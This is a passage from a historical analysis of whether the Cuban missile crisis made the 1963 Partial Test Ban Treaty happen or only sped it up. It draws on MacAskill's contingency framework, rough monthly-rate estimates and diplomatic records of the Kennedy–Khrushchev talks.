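*What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2022), offers another way to quantify the claim that a change would have happened anyway. MacAskill calls a change *contingent* if, without a few specific actions, it would not have happened for a very long time, or ever. The novel *Jane Eyre* is very contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not. The extinction of the glyptodonts, giant relatives of the armadillo, was probably not very contingent, because if the hunters who killed the last ones had spared them, other hunters would probably have killed them later.

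MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The significance, persistence, contingency framework*, make this more exact. They split the value of an event's result into three factors:

- *Significance* is how much better or worse the resulting state of affairs makes the world per unit of time.
- *Persistence* is how long that state of affairs lasts.
- *Contingency* is the share of that time which we owe to the event, because the state of affairs would not have existed then without it.

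For a treaty, the calculation is easy if we know what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose a crisis leads governments to sign a treaty that lasts 50 years, and without the crisis they would have signed the same text seven months later, with the same end date. The crisis is responsible for 7 of the treaty's 600 months, so the contingency is about 1 percent. If the governments would never have signed without the crisis, the contingency is 100 percent.

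When we do not know, we can use expected times. If any treaty in the invented example lasts until 600 months after the shock, the shock accounts for about 26 percent of the expected time under a treaty with 24 months to the closing date, and about 2 percent with 240 months. This measure separates the two cases much as the formula for the gain does, but it also gives an accelerant some credit. *Visualizations of the significance persistence contingency*, an online essay about the framework, makes the same point with two equally valuable reforms, counting it as better to bring forward the one that would otherwise have come later.

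That credit depends heavily on how long the treaty matters. A seven-month delay is 1 percent of 50 years but 12 percent of five. If a treaty lasted for ever, any finite delay would be a negligible share of its life. According to the book's *End Notes*, it helps to assume an end date for the universe, since some states of affairs would otherwise last for ever. For arms control, a more useful end date might be when the treaty lapses or the weapons it covers stop mattering.

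The notes also warn against multiplying the averages of the three factors. For example, a treaty might be equally likely to last 50 years or two years. If it lasts 50, it would have come anyway, and if it lasts two, it exists only because of the crisis. Average persistence is 26 years and average contingency is one half, so multiplying them gives 13 years of treaty due to the crisis. The right answer is one year, because there is a half chance that the crisis added two years and a half chance that it added none.

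MacAskill and colleagues present the framework mainly as a way to estimate how much good or harm an event did, and say that other approaches may suit some situations better. Its drawback for judging shocks is that one number covers both a change of date and a change of odds. A contingency of 5 percent could mean that the crisis certainly brought a 50-year treaty forward by two and a half years. It could also mean that, without the crisis, there was a 95 percent chance that the treaty would have come on the same day and a 5 percent chance that it would never have come. The expected time under a treaty is the same in both cases, but the crisis changed the odds of having one only in the second.

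## Reconstructing where the talks stood before October 1962

The baseline is the likely course of the talks without the crisis. The best evidence for it is what both governments wrote and said before 15 October 1962, when CIA analysts found the missiles on aerial photographs. Memoirs and later interviews are less useful here because the participants knew that a treaty had followed the crisis and could hardly avoid connecting the two.

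The earlier Soviet documents have a weakness too. Khrushchev had been secretly shipping weapons to Cuba since the summer, so when he wrote to Kennedy about a test ban that September, he also had a reason to keep Washington calm.

### The offers of 1959 and 1961

On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev proposing a ban on tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev turned it down, but the Americans did not withdraw it. In June 1961 their delegation in Geneva advised Washington, in a telegram published by the State Department, to say only that the 1959 offer "still stands" and not to put forward any treaty language. The delegates had presented a comprehensive draft that April and did not want a partial one to distract from it.

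An offer is live only if one side has terms definite enough to sign and the other side is at least considering them. In June 1961 the American offer of 1959 to ban atmospheric tests was still standing but was not live, because there was no text for Moscow to accept and the American negotiators did not want to write one. Historians who find the proposal on the record from 1959 onwards may wrongly conclude that Moscow could have had a treaty at any time by accepting it.

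Arthur Dean, who led the American delegation, still opposed an atmospheric offer two months later. In *Memorandum from Dean to Bundy, August 4*, he accepted that the offer might bring some public advantage, but thought the loss of support for the full treaty would outweigh that.

The Soviet announcement of 30 August 1961 that testing would resume changed the American position within days. On 3 September, *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement* (Kennedy, 1961) offered an immediate end to atmospheric tests that produced fallout. The two Western governments asked for no new controls, because they thought they could already detect such tests. They wanted the three delegations to meet in Geneva by 9 September to record the agreement.

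This offer stood for less than a week. The Soviet delegate in Geneva, Semyon Tsarapkin, answered it by reading out his government's statement of 30 August, according to a chronology in the nuclear archive of the human rights group ICAAD. On 5 September, four days before his own deadline, Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume, according to the U.S. State Department. Khrushchev then refused the offer, calling it a "dishonest deal" in the ICAAD chronology's account, because the United States had been preparing for underground tests and could use them to go on improving its weapons. Soviet negotiators made much the same objection a year later.

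### Why Washington revived the idea in 1962

Kennedy said that autumn that he was still prepared to sign an atmospheric ban. Yet in January 1962 Carl Kaysen, a deputy to the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, discussed such a treaty as a new initiative, which is another sign that nobody considered the old offer still open. In *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kaysen thought it "much more likely than not" that Moscow would refuse. The United States was far ahead in underground testing, and he estimated that the Soviet programme might lose the equivalent of a year catching up. He still argued for making the offer because success, though unlikely, would be worth a lot.

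Kaysen also expected that if the United States went ahead with the atmospheric tests it was planning for the spring, the Soviet Union would respond with more of its own. He thought the next chance of a pause would then come only after each side had finished at least two series, which would take three or four years. The American tests ran from late April to early November 1962, so on his forecast the next opening would have come in 1965 or 1966.

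Washington returned to the idea within months, mainly because the comprehensive talks were stuck. American research on detecting underground explosions, the Vela programme, seemed to allow a smaller monitoring system and fewer inspections, partly because an old error in converting earthquake magnitudes had been corrected. But the Soviet government was refusing all inspections, so asking for fewer did not help. The State Department's *Memorandum of NSC Meeting, July 27* records that Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued against naming a number, because the neutral countries at Geneva would only try to bargain it down. He proposed starting with an atmospheric ban, which needed no inspections, and working towards a comprehensive one later. John McCone, the director of the CIA, read out Eisenhower's letter of April 1959 and remarked that its proposal and reasons were almost identical to Rusk's.

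Washington also had to offer something soon. The British wanted progress, and eight non-aligned countries at the Geneva conference were losing hope of an agreement and might propose their own plan before the UN General Assembly met. American officials also worried about the spread of nuclear weapons, which Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara estimated sixteen more states could acquire within ten years. But a comprehensive treaty with weaker controls was sure to meet resistance in the Senate.

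Kennedy's advisers disagreed about which treaty to present. *Memorandum for the File Prepared by McCone, August 2* records that at a meeting on 30 July Dean favoured a comprehensive draft and Rusk wanted to propose the atmospheric ban first. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy*, Dean predicted that the Soviet government would reject a ban on atmospheric tests alone, because it knew how far behind it was in underground testing.

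Dean explained another objection at a meeting on 1 August that Kennedy secretly taped (transcript in Naftali, Eliades and colleagues, 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*). He said Moscow had proposed an atmospheric ban together with a moratorium on underground tests the previous November. If Washington now offered the atmospheric ban, he argued, other countries might press it to accept the moratorium too, without inspection. Washington would then have given away its best bargaining asset and be unable to test underground either.

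The compromise was to present both treaties. Dean's instructions that August were to pursue the comprehensive ban and to suggest the partial one if the two sides could not agree on controls.

### The draft of 27 August and the Soviet reply

The two drafts went to the Geneva conference on 27 August. In *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1962) expressed a strong preference for the comprehensive draft but said both governments would conclude an early agreement on the other if it was "the widest area of agreement possible at this time."

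The comprehensive draft would have created a fifteen-member international commission, a network of monitoring stations and a yearly quota of inspections. The partial draft required none of these, and the United Nations' *Draft treaty* (1962) is only four pages long. It allowed a country to withdraw if it believed that another party had broken the treaty, or if a test by a country outside the treaty or by an unidentified state had endangered its security. The country first had to call a conference and explain its reasons.

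Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, rejected this offer the next day. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), he argued that banning three kinds of test would make the fourth kind, underground tests, legal. To show how much underground tests mattered, he quoted Dean, who had told the conference eleven days earlier that small ones could produce large military results. Kuznetsov said the Soviet Union would not conclude any agreement that allowed underground explosions.

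Joseph Godber, the British delegate, compared the partial ban to arranging marriages for three of four unmarried mothers while still looking for the father of the fourth child. Kuznetsov replied that the analogy was out of place. Dean ruled out an uninspected moratorium on underground tests, whatever it was called, and complained that Moscow had broken its word when it resumed testing in September 1961.

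### Khrushchev's letter of 28 September

Khrushchev took a softer line in private. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), he began with the American aim of an agreement by 1 January 1963 and promised that "we will not make you wait". He still preferred a comprehensive ban, and to make one easier he accepted an idea that British scientists had recently put forward at one of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West. Each nuclear power would have two or three unmanned seismic stations on its territory to record underground tremors. He called this "mechanical control without men".

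If the Western governments were not ready for that, he was willing to sign a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, as the August draft did. But he stopped short of accepting that draft, writing in the next paragraph that it was "impossible to agree" to such a treaty if the United States meant to continue testing underground. The Soviet Union would then have to test too, and would do so in the atmosphere.

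His proposed solution was to pause underground tests while the two sides negotiated a ban on them. He suggested a five-year pause, not an unlimited one. He said that if they had not agreed by then and the United States resumed underground tests, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test in the other three environments again.

A partial ban was meant to avoid the dispute over inspection, but Khrushchev's condition brought it back. For five years, Kennedy would have had to accept an uninspected halt to underground testing, which his negotiators had been refusing in the comprehensive talks. The ban on atmospheric tests would also have lasted only as long as that halt.

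Some later accounts leave the condition out. *Cuban Missile Crisis September 1962*, an online timeline from JFK: The Last Speech, states that on 4 September Khrushchev "accepted" the proposal to ban tests in the three environments. But in his letter of 28 September, Khrushchev reminded Kennedy that their earlier exchange had already covered his plan for underground tests, so his earlier acceptance very probably came with the same condition. Anybody who knows that the three governments signed such a ban the following August can easily mistake a conditional acceptance for an unconditional one.

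### Kennedy's reply of 8 October

Kennedy went through the letter the next day with Charles Bohlen and Llewellyn Thompson, both former ambassadors to Moscow. *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues, shows that the private American position had been more flexible than the public one. Kennedy believed that his brother Robert, who had met the Soviet ambassador on 18 September, had mentioned a pause of perhaps six months. Bohlen called five years "nonsense, of course". Thompson guessed that the Soviet government would settle for three years and doubted that it would go below two and a half. Kennedy said of even three years without inspection, "I don't see much advantage to us in that proposition."

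Kennedy answered formally on 8 October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He welcomed the unmanned stations but wanted more of them, along with a modest number of on-site inspections. He did not mention six months. He rejected the five-year pause and said he could not justify asking the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the underground talks failed. He still thought the two sides were "within striking distance" of a ban in the three environments. He too wanted to meet the 1 January target, and he looked forward to talks resuming on 12 November.

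The remaining disagreement was over underground tests. Khrushchev would sign a partial ban only if it came with a pause of several years in those tests, and Kennedy would not agree to such a pause without inspections.

### How close the two sides were

Kennedy's phrase "striking distance" suggests that the governments were one concession apart, and in a sense they were. They had a text and a date, and neither side wanted inspections for the three environments. If Khrushchev had dropped his demand for a pause, or Kennedy had accepted one, the negotiators would have had little left to do.

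But we can't judge how hard the concessions were to make by counting them. Khrushchev had held to his objection since September 1961, and he had a military reason for it, the American lead in underground testing. He still insisted on a pause, though he had shown some flexibility about its length. Kennedy did not want a long pause without inspections, and it would have been hard to defend in the Senate.

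On a more cynical reading, Washington made its offers expecting Moscow to refuse and hoping to benefit from the refusal. American records give this some support. In July 1961, before a round of the comprehensive talks, Bundy's *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* described "one last effort" by Dean in Geneva and set out what the president would announce when it failed. Later that year, *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, October 12* suggested renewing the American treaty offer so that the public would think more about Washington's wish to stop testing and less about its plans to continue. At the meeting of 30 July 1962, Kennedy expected no real progress until both sides had finished their current tests, but saw an advantage in having the General Assembly blame the Russians.

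The most quotable evidence, from the tape of 1 August, does not show what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had accepted the partial draft. Kennedy talks about making an offer after which "the cat then is on the Russians' backs", and Robert Lovett, a former secretary of defense, tells him, "I don't think this is a negotiation". But they were discussing how many inspections to ask for in a comprehensive treaty, and Lovett wanted to say nothing about an atmospheric ban for the time being.

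Other records suggest that Kennedy would have signed. On 27 July he worried that Moscow might actually accept an atmospheric ban from 1 January 1963, after a series of tests that could reveal important Soviet advances, so he cannot have been certain of a refusal. Kaysen had written that a better public position was not a sufficient reason for making the offer. The letter of 8 October was secret, so Kennedy could not have written it to impress the General Assembly, although "striking distance" may have been partly politeness.

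The two readings can also be reconciled, because a government can expect a refusal, plan to use it, and still honour its offer if the other side accepts. This probably best describes the US government's position in August 1962. The main uncertainty in the baseline is therefore Khrushchev's position, and the American expectation of refusal is evidence about it. Dean and Kaysen both predicted that the Soviet government would refuse, and both gave the reason that Khrushchev and Kuznetsov later gave.

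### A monthly rate from 48 months without a treaty

The talks opened on 31 October 1958 and the crisis ended on 28 October 1962, so the negotiators had gone almost 48 months without a treaty. That gives a rough idea of how likely they were to reach one in any given month.

Dividing zero treaties by 48 months gives a rate of zero, but four years of failure cannot establish that a treaty was impossible. Statisticians often deal with a count of zero by adding a small amount to it. Adding half an event gives 0.5 ÷ 48, or about 1 percent a month. Adding a whole event, as if the treaty had arrived just as the record ended, gives 1 ÷ 48, or about 2 percent a month. Both methods are conventional when there is no prior information about the rate, but the choice matters because the second estimate is double the first.

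To find an upper limit on the monthly rate, h, we can ask how high it could have been before 48 months without a treaty became very surprising. The chance of no treaty in 48 months is e^(−48h). Setting this to 5 percent gives 48h = 3.0, so h is about 6 percent a month. This is the *rule of three*: if something has not happened in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is roughly 3 ÷ n.

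| Assumption | Monthly rate | Average wait for a treaty | Chance of a treaty within nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an event | 1.0% | 8 years | 9% |
| One event | 2.1% | 4 years | 17% |
| Upper bound | 6.3% | 16 months | 43% |

The last column uses nine months because the three governments signed roughly nine months after the crisis. At any of these rates, a treaty by August 1963 would have been less likely than not without the crisis. That is some evidence about the date, but much weaker evidence about whether a treaty would have come at all. At 2 percent a month, a treaty within ten years would have been about 92 percent likely.

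The result also depends on which months we count. Negotiators spent most of the 48 months on a comprehensive ban, but the outcome in question is a partial one. Counting from Eisenhower's letter of April 1959 leaves 42 months and hardly changes the figures, but it assumes his offer stayed open throughout. A partial offer was actually open for only six days in 1961 and about two months in 1962. Half an event in two months is a rate of 25 percent a month, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 150 percent, which rules out nothing. Using the longer record is therefore a compromise. It includes many months when nobody was seriously negotiating a partial ban, but the same three governments were negotiating and underground testing was already the main obstacle.

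### Why autumn 1962 may have been different

The monthly chance of a treaty was probably higher that autumn than its average over the previous four years. The negotiators had a short text that avoided the inspection dispute. The leaders were writing to each other privately about the same target date, and the current test series were due to end soon, which would have made it easier for both sides to stop. A monthly chance of 4 percent would raise the chance of a treaty within nine months to 30 percent.

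An agreement still faced obstacles. Kennedy had said in July that he could go to the Senate only after the Soviet tests had ended and his experts had found no breakthrough in them. Khrushchev wrote in his September letter that he had put the German question "on ice" until after the American elections in November, and Kennedy expected a new and more dangerous challenge in Berlin after that. Without missiles in Cuba, there might instead have been another Berlin crisis that winter, like the one during which the moratorium had collapsed.

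The rate could have been close to zero, the blocked case in the split-population model, if Khrushchev would never have signed without a long pause in underground tests and Kennedy would never have granted one. The most direct evidence from before the crisis is Thompson's guess that Khrushchev would bargain over the length of the pause but would not go below two and a half years. Kennedy saw little advantage in a three-year pause, which suggests that agreement would have been difficult.

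A reasonable central estimate for the baseline is 2 percent a month, with a range of 1 to 6 percent. This estimate is based on the assumption that Khrushchev's condition was a bargaining position he might have given up without a crisis, but nothing he wrote before October 1962 settles whether it was.

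## Finding what changed between the crisis and the treaty

By July 1963 Khrushchev had dropped his demand for a long pause in underground tests, which had been the main obstacle to a partial ban the previous autumn. To judge the missile crisis's effect, we need to know why he dropped that demand and whether he would have done so without the crisis.

In December 1962 the Soviets offered to allow on-site inspections. Of their concessions, this one is the most clearly linked to the crisis, but it is the wrong one to look at because the treaty contains no inspections.

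### The text that Moscow accepted

Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, who led the American and British delegations, met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on 15 July 1963. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev said near the start that he would not accept even one inspection but was ready to sign a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Khrushchev did not ask for a pause in underground tests.

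Khrushchev handed over a short Soviet draft, and Harriman gave him the Western text of August 1962. The Soviet draft mentioned France, which had nuclear weapons but was not at the talks, and Khrushchev agreed that afternoon to remove the reference. He also wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, though he never made it a condition of the test ban. On 17 July the American delegation still feared that he might hold up the test ban to get one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department*.

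The final treaty is close to the August 1962 draft, with two changes of substance:

- The draft made provision for nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, pointed this out at the first meeting, and Khrushchev said that it made the draft a "different proposition". The final text forbids every kind of nuclear explosion in the three environments.
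- The draft let a country withdraw only after a violation or a test by an outsider. The final text lets a country leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests.

Washington gave up peaceful explosions and Moscow accepted a more vaguely worded right to withdraw, apparently as a trade. Clemens (1965), in *Moscow and Arms Control*, writes that a "circumlocution" overcame strong Soviet resistance to the withdrawal clause. On 18 July Harriman, of the American delegation, reminded Gromyko that Kennedy needed sixty-seven votes in the Senate (Office of the Historian, *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*).

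Neither change had anything to do with Cuba. Since the negotiators settled both within ten days, they could probably have done the same in the autumn of 1962 if the dispute over underground tests had been out of the way.

### The letters of October and the offer of December

The letters of 28 October 1962 depended on the crisis, since Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote them to end it. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Kennedy was the one who brought up the test ban, naming it as a priority along with the spread of nuclear weapons.

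Kennedy and Khrushchev had been writing to each other about a test ban weeks before the crisis, and the talks were due to resume on 12 November. Without the crisis, they would have returned to the subject within about two weeks of when they did.

Khrushchev's letter of 19 December matters more because it contained a concession. He offered two or three on-site inspections a year and three unmanned seismic stations. He also wrote that the end of the Cuban crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of nuclear tests. This is the leaders' most direct statement linking the crisis to the negotiations, but Khrushchev wanted Kennedy to accept his terms, so he had reason to say that the moment was right.

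Burr and Montford note that three inspections a year had been the usual Soviet figure until late 1961, when Moscow began to refuse them all. So if the crisis produced the December offer, it only returned the Soviet position on inspections to roughly where it had been a year earlier.

### What Arthur Dean had offered

A conversation in New York on 30 October led Khrushchev to think that two or three inspections would be enough. Vasily Kuznetsov, who was there to settle the removal of the missiles, met Arthur Dean, and Khrushchev understood afterwards that Washington would accept between two and four a year. Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten.

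Dean may not have been the only source of the confusion. In *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Rusk recorded a claim that Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had made to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and campaigner against nuclear tests. Zhukov said Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had told him two or three inspections would be enough.

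Kennedy (1963) corrected the number of inspections in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, sent privately on 28 December. He pointed out that eight to ten was already a reduction from twelve to twenty, and said he had hoped Khrushchev would make a similar move. He also objected that the three seismic stations would be outside the areas with the most earthquakes, where stations would be most useful for telling an earthquake from a test. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations but kept to two or three inspections.

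Wittner writes that Khrushchev had persuaded other Soviet leaders to accept inspections, believing this would settle the matter, and felt betrayed when it did not. Zhukov told Cousins that the Soviet leaders thought they had been "hoodwinked".

The crisis probably contributed to this misunderstanding by bringing Kuznetsov to New York. But a dispute over the number of inspections was likely anyway. An agreement would have required Moscow to accept about three times as many as it had ever offered, or Washington to defend a much smaller number in the Senate.

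Khrushchev withdrew his December offer of two or three inspections when he met Harriman in July. The offer may have helped keep the two governments talking during the winter, but those talks were about a comprehensive ban.

### The stalled spring

The negotiators made no progress on inspections in early 1963. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections a year, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. Khrushchev would not go above three. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, argued that the United States needed to test in every environment to keep its lead. If they had opposed a treaty in the Senate hearings, it would have failed.

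Late that month the American and British ambassadors saw Khrushchev in Moscow. Officials said he had received a new plan for resolving the inspection dispute (The Press, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, 1963).

Burr and Montford write that Khrushchev rejected a partial ban out of hand until late spring. The historian Vojtech Mastny, writing in 2008 with newer archival evidence, argues that Khrushchev had already privately accepted the idea in April.

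If Mastny is right, several events often used to explain the change happened too late to have caused it. Kennedy's speech at American University was in June, and so was the Chinese open letter that ended any realistic hope of repairing relations between Moscow and Beijing. By April, though, the inspection talks were clearly failing again, which left a partial ban as the only treaty Khrushchev was likely to get. That would have been just as true without the crisis, and it might have become clear sooner, because Moscow was refusing all inspections in the autumn of 1962.

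### Kennedy's speech of 10 June

Cousins contributed to the speech. He saw Khrushchev in April and found him angry about the inspections. According to Wittner, after six hours Khrushchev accepted there had been an honest misunderstanding, but said the next move was up to Kennedy. Cousins went home and urged Kennedy to make a dramatic appeal for peace, then prepared a draft that Kennedy's speechwriter used. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, later wrote that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech on its own.

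The crisis may have helped Cousins get involved. He first went to Moscow in December 1962 on a mission for the Vatican, and one of his tasks was to complain about how Soviet propaganda had used Vatican statements during the crisis. But he had been campaigning against nuclear tests since the mid-1950s, and Kennedy had other ways to reach Khrushchev. Without the crisis there might have been no speech like this one, but Kennedy could still have proposed new talks.

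The speech's effect on Khrushchev is harder to judge. Two Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and Clemens reports that Khrushchev welcomed its call for better relations but complained that it did not deal with Germany or Taiwan. He later told Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt. However, the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the speech dates this remark to 26 July, the day after the negotiators initialled the treaty, when it was easy to praise the speech.

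Mastny's evidence for April counts against the idea that the speech changed Khrushchev's mind, though the speech may have made it easier for him to announce a decision he had already made. Moscow had also seen an earlier encouraging sign from Washington. On 29 May Rusk supported a group of senators proposing a partial ban, and a Soviet magazine reported this on 7 June, three days before Kennedy spoke.

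Khrushchev announced his new position in East Berlin on 2 July. The Western governments had been offering the partial draft for ten months, so his announcement removed the main obstacle. The Moscow talks opened thirteen days later.

### A changed view of nuclear danger

The most familiar explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders into arms control. Seaborg, in *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, describes trust growing gradually between them, beginning with the peaceful end of the crisis. Burr and Montford think the danger made both sides more interested in a treaty. Recent historical work suggests that the leaders had good reason to be frightened. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60: Where Do We Stand?*, reviews this work and finds that historians increasingly see the crisis as a near-catastrophe that ended in a lucky draw rather than as an American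 victory.

Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, accept that neither superpower was seriously willing to risk nuclear war after October 1962. But they treat Cuba as one of several crises, along with Berlin and Taiwan, that had been making both sides more cautious since 1958. They also stress pressures inside each alliance, which a history of the superpowers alone would miss. If they are right, some of this caution would have existed without Cuba.

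Khrushchev told Harriman that nuclear war would destroy robbers and robbed alike. But he had been arguing for peaceful coexistence with the West since 1956, so a remark like this does not show that the Cuban crisis had changed his mind.

The timing also weakens this explanation. Fear should have had the most effect soon after the crisis, and the December offer fits that. But Khrushchev dropped his demand for a pause in underground tests much later, some time between April and July, after months of worsening argument over inspections.

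A test ban was also an indirect way to make another crisis like Cuba less dangerous. The obvious remedy was the hot line, an emergency link between the White House and the Kremlin. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, and Time reported that Harriman took three tons of hot line equipment to Moscow. We can attribute the hot line to the crisis more confidently than we can the test ban.

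The crisis may have affected Kennedy more. Seaborg thought so, and Kennedy's letters, his use of Cousins and his June speech suggest that he was working hard for a treaty. But the American terms for a partial ban were nearly the same in July 1963 as in August 1962. Kennedy's efforts could make it easier for Khrushchev to accept those terms, but it was Khrushchev who had to change his position on underground tests.

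### The quarrel with China

On 18 July Harriman sent Washington a different explanation in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department*. He wrote that Khrushchev's main concern was his struggle with the Chinese leadership over who would lead the communist movement. Since China would not join a test ban, Khrushchev would try to get almost every other country to sign, leaving the Chinese isolated on an issue that mattered a great deal in poorer countries.

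Harriman had some evidence for this. The year before, Zhukov had said that world opinion would force China to join if the two superpowers agreed. Harriman now asked him whether he still thought so. Zhukov answered that "all 130 countries" should sign, and that the pressure on China from poorer countries, especially in Africa, would then be very strong. Harriman also thought the theory explained why Khrushchev cared so much about France joining.

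This is good evidence of how Khrushchev might use a treaty but weaker evidence of why he had agreed to one. Zhukov was a journalist, not a member of the Soviet leadership, and Harriman had asked him about China. Harriman called the theory "still too nebulous" to affect his negotiating tactics. He had raised China with Khrushchev and Gromyko and learned nothing.

Historians have nevertheless given the theory a lot of weight. William Taubman, Khrushchev's biographer, argues that once relations with Beijing were beyond repair, Khrushchev no longer needed to appease it. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, makes the stronger claim that the open conflict with China explains why Moscow accepted a partial ban that it could have had at any time in the previous year.

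This explanation accounts for the timing better than the others. While Moscow still hoped to keep China as an ally, a treaty with Washington would have put the alliance at risk. After the break, that concern largely disappeared, and the treaty became useful against China. The Chinese reaction suggests that Beijing's leaders saw this too. According to the CIA, American monitors found that Chinese media first acknowledged Khrushchev's offer on 11 July, nine days after he made it, and then attacked it as "capitulation" in increasingly bitter terms.

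Still, the final break between the Soviet Union and China came too late to have caused Khrushchev's decision. Their July talks in Moscow collapsed only after he had announced that he would accept a partial ban. This timing is consistent with Mastny's account. He thinks that Khrushchev had already decided in April, and that the collapse "cleared the way" for a treaty both superpowers wanted.

Clemens gives evidence that Moscow was willing to offend China before the missile crisis. According to a later Chinese statement, the Soviet government told Beijing on 25 August 1962 that it had responded favourably to an American proposal to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China protested on 3 September and 20 October 1962, before Kennedy announced that there were missiles in Cuba, and again on 6 June 1963. The statement comes from one side of a bitter quarrel, but Soviet proposals in Geneva and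 at the United Nations that autumn were broadly consistent with it.

Washington had its own reasons to sign, since a treaty might restrain or isolate China. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Moscow would consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Wang (2020), in a University of Chicago thesis, argues that Kennedy's government wanted to exploit the Sino-Soviet quarrel more than to make it worse, partly because it hoped that Moscow could still restrain Beijing. These American aims did not depend on the Cuban crisis either.

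### Fallout, finished tests, cost and Germany

Public fear of fallout helps explain why the leaders wanted a partial ban at all. Khrushchev told Harriman that the treaty would reassure people that the atmosphere would not be contaminated further, and that this would be a "big thing indeed". Wittner emphasises the organised protest, much of it helped by Cousins, that kept attention on the issue. But this fear was years old and had not been enough to make Khrushchev drop the pause in 1962, so something else must have changed.

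The end of the test series is a better candidate for what changed. Kennedy had been waiting for it, and both sides had finished by the end of December 1962. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that there had been enough tests and both sides could continue building weapons from what they had learned. If he believed this, the American lead in underground testing would have worried him less than it had the year before.

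We should not rely too heavily on that remark, because Khrushchev was arguing for a non-aggression pact at the time. He wanted to show that a test ban alone would not stop the arms race, and saying that further tests were unnecessary helped his case. The test schedule is firmer evidence. Both series were under way before the missiles were discovered and would almost certainly have ended that winter anyway.

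Khrushchev was also concerned about the cost of weapons. He opened the meeting of 15 July by complaining about military spending and later proposed freezing military budgets at their 1963 levels. Western diplomats told *Time* that he wanted to cut the cost of tests and weapons to raise Soviet living standards. He had good reason to look for savings, since his farm reforms were failing. He had told Cousins in December that agriculture was in crisis.

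But a partial ban was a poor way to save money. It left both countries free to build weapons, and underground tests cost more than tests in the open air. Cost would have given Khrushchev a stronger reason to want the comprehensive ban he was giving up than the partial one. Clemens thinks that economic and domestic pressures affected Soviet arms control policy less than the military balance and relations with other countries did.

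The remaining explanation is Moscow's fear that West Germany would get nuclear weapons, either its own or through the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles. Wenger and Suri think this fear and American nuclear superiority lay behind Khrushchev's threatening behaviour in the Berlin and Cuban crises. Harriman told Khrushchev that Washington thought no country could develop nuclear weapons without testing in the atmosphere, so a partial test ban could have eased the fear. Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of the Cold War in Europe, treats the treaty as part of a broader settlement that kept West Germany non-nuclear.

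But if Germany had been Khrushchev's main reason, we might expect him to have pressed for a wider agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Harriman reported that Khrushchev and Gromyko had dismissed the subject several times. They may have thought the test ban did enough, or not wanted to discuss China. The fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany was real, but it was already several years old.

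### Which explanations needed the crisis

| Explanation | Would it have applied without the crisis? | How well does it explain the change in 1963? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed view of nuclear danger | Only in part | Better for the December offer than for dropping the pause |
| Quarrel with China | Yes, though perhaps later | Fairly well |
| Failure of the talks on inspections | Yes, possibly sooner | Fairly well, especially if Khrushchev decided in April |
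| End of the test series | Yes | In part |
| Public fear of fallout | Yes | Poorly, since it was not new |
| Cost of the arms race | Yes | Poorly |
| Fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany | Yes | In part |

Counting the rows could mislead, because one strong reason could have mattered more than six weak ones. But the explanation that depended most on the crisis does not fit the timing of the decisive concession very well, and the two that fit best would have applied without the crisis. This suggests that the crisis probably sped up Khrushchev's change of position rather than caused it.

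Historians disagree about how much the crisis mattered. Seaborg puts the most emphasis on it. Clemens, writing only two years after the treaty, thought that Soviet policy depended mainly on the military balance, with China as a major influence. He also saw a stronger Soviet interest in arms control from 1962, which is consistent with an effect of the crisis but does not establish one. Mastny thinks the crisis made Khrushchev want to relax tensions but left him too weak politically to compromise. Taubman and Zubok put more weight on China when they explain the final decision.

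Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for their 1997 history of the crisis, argue that Soviet leaders sent the missiles partly because they feared losing Cuba to Chinese influence. If so, the quarrel with China contributed to both the crisis and the treaty, and could explain some of the apparent connection between them.

### Did Cuba make the quarrel with China worse?

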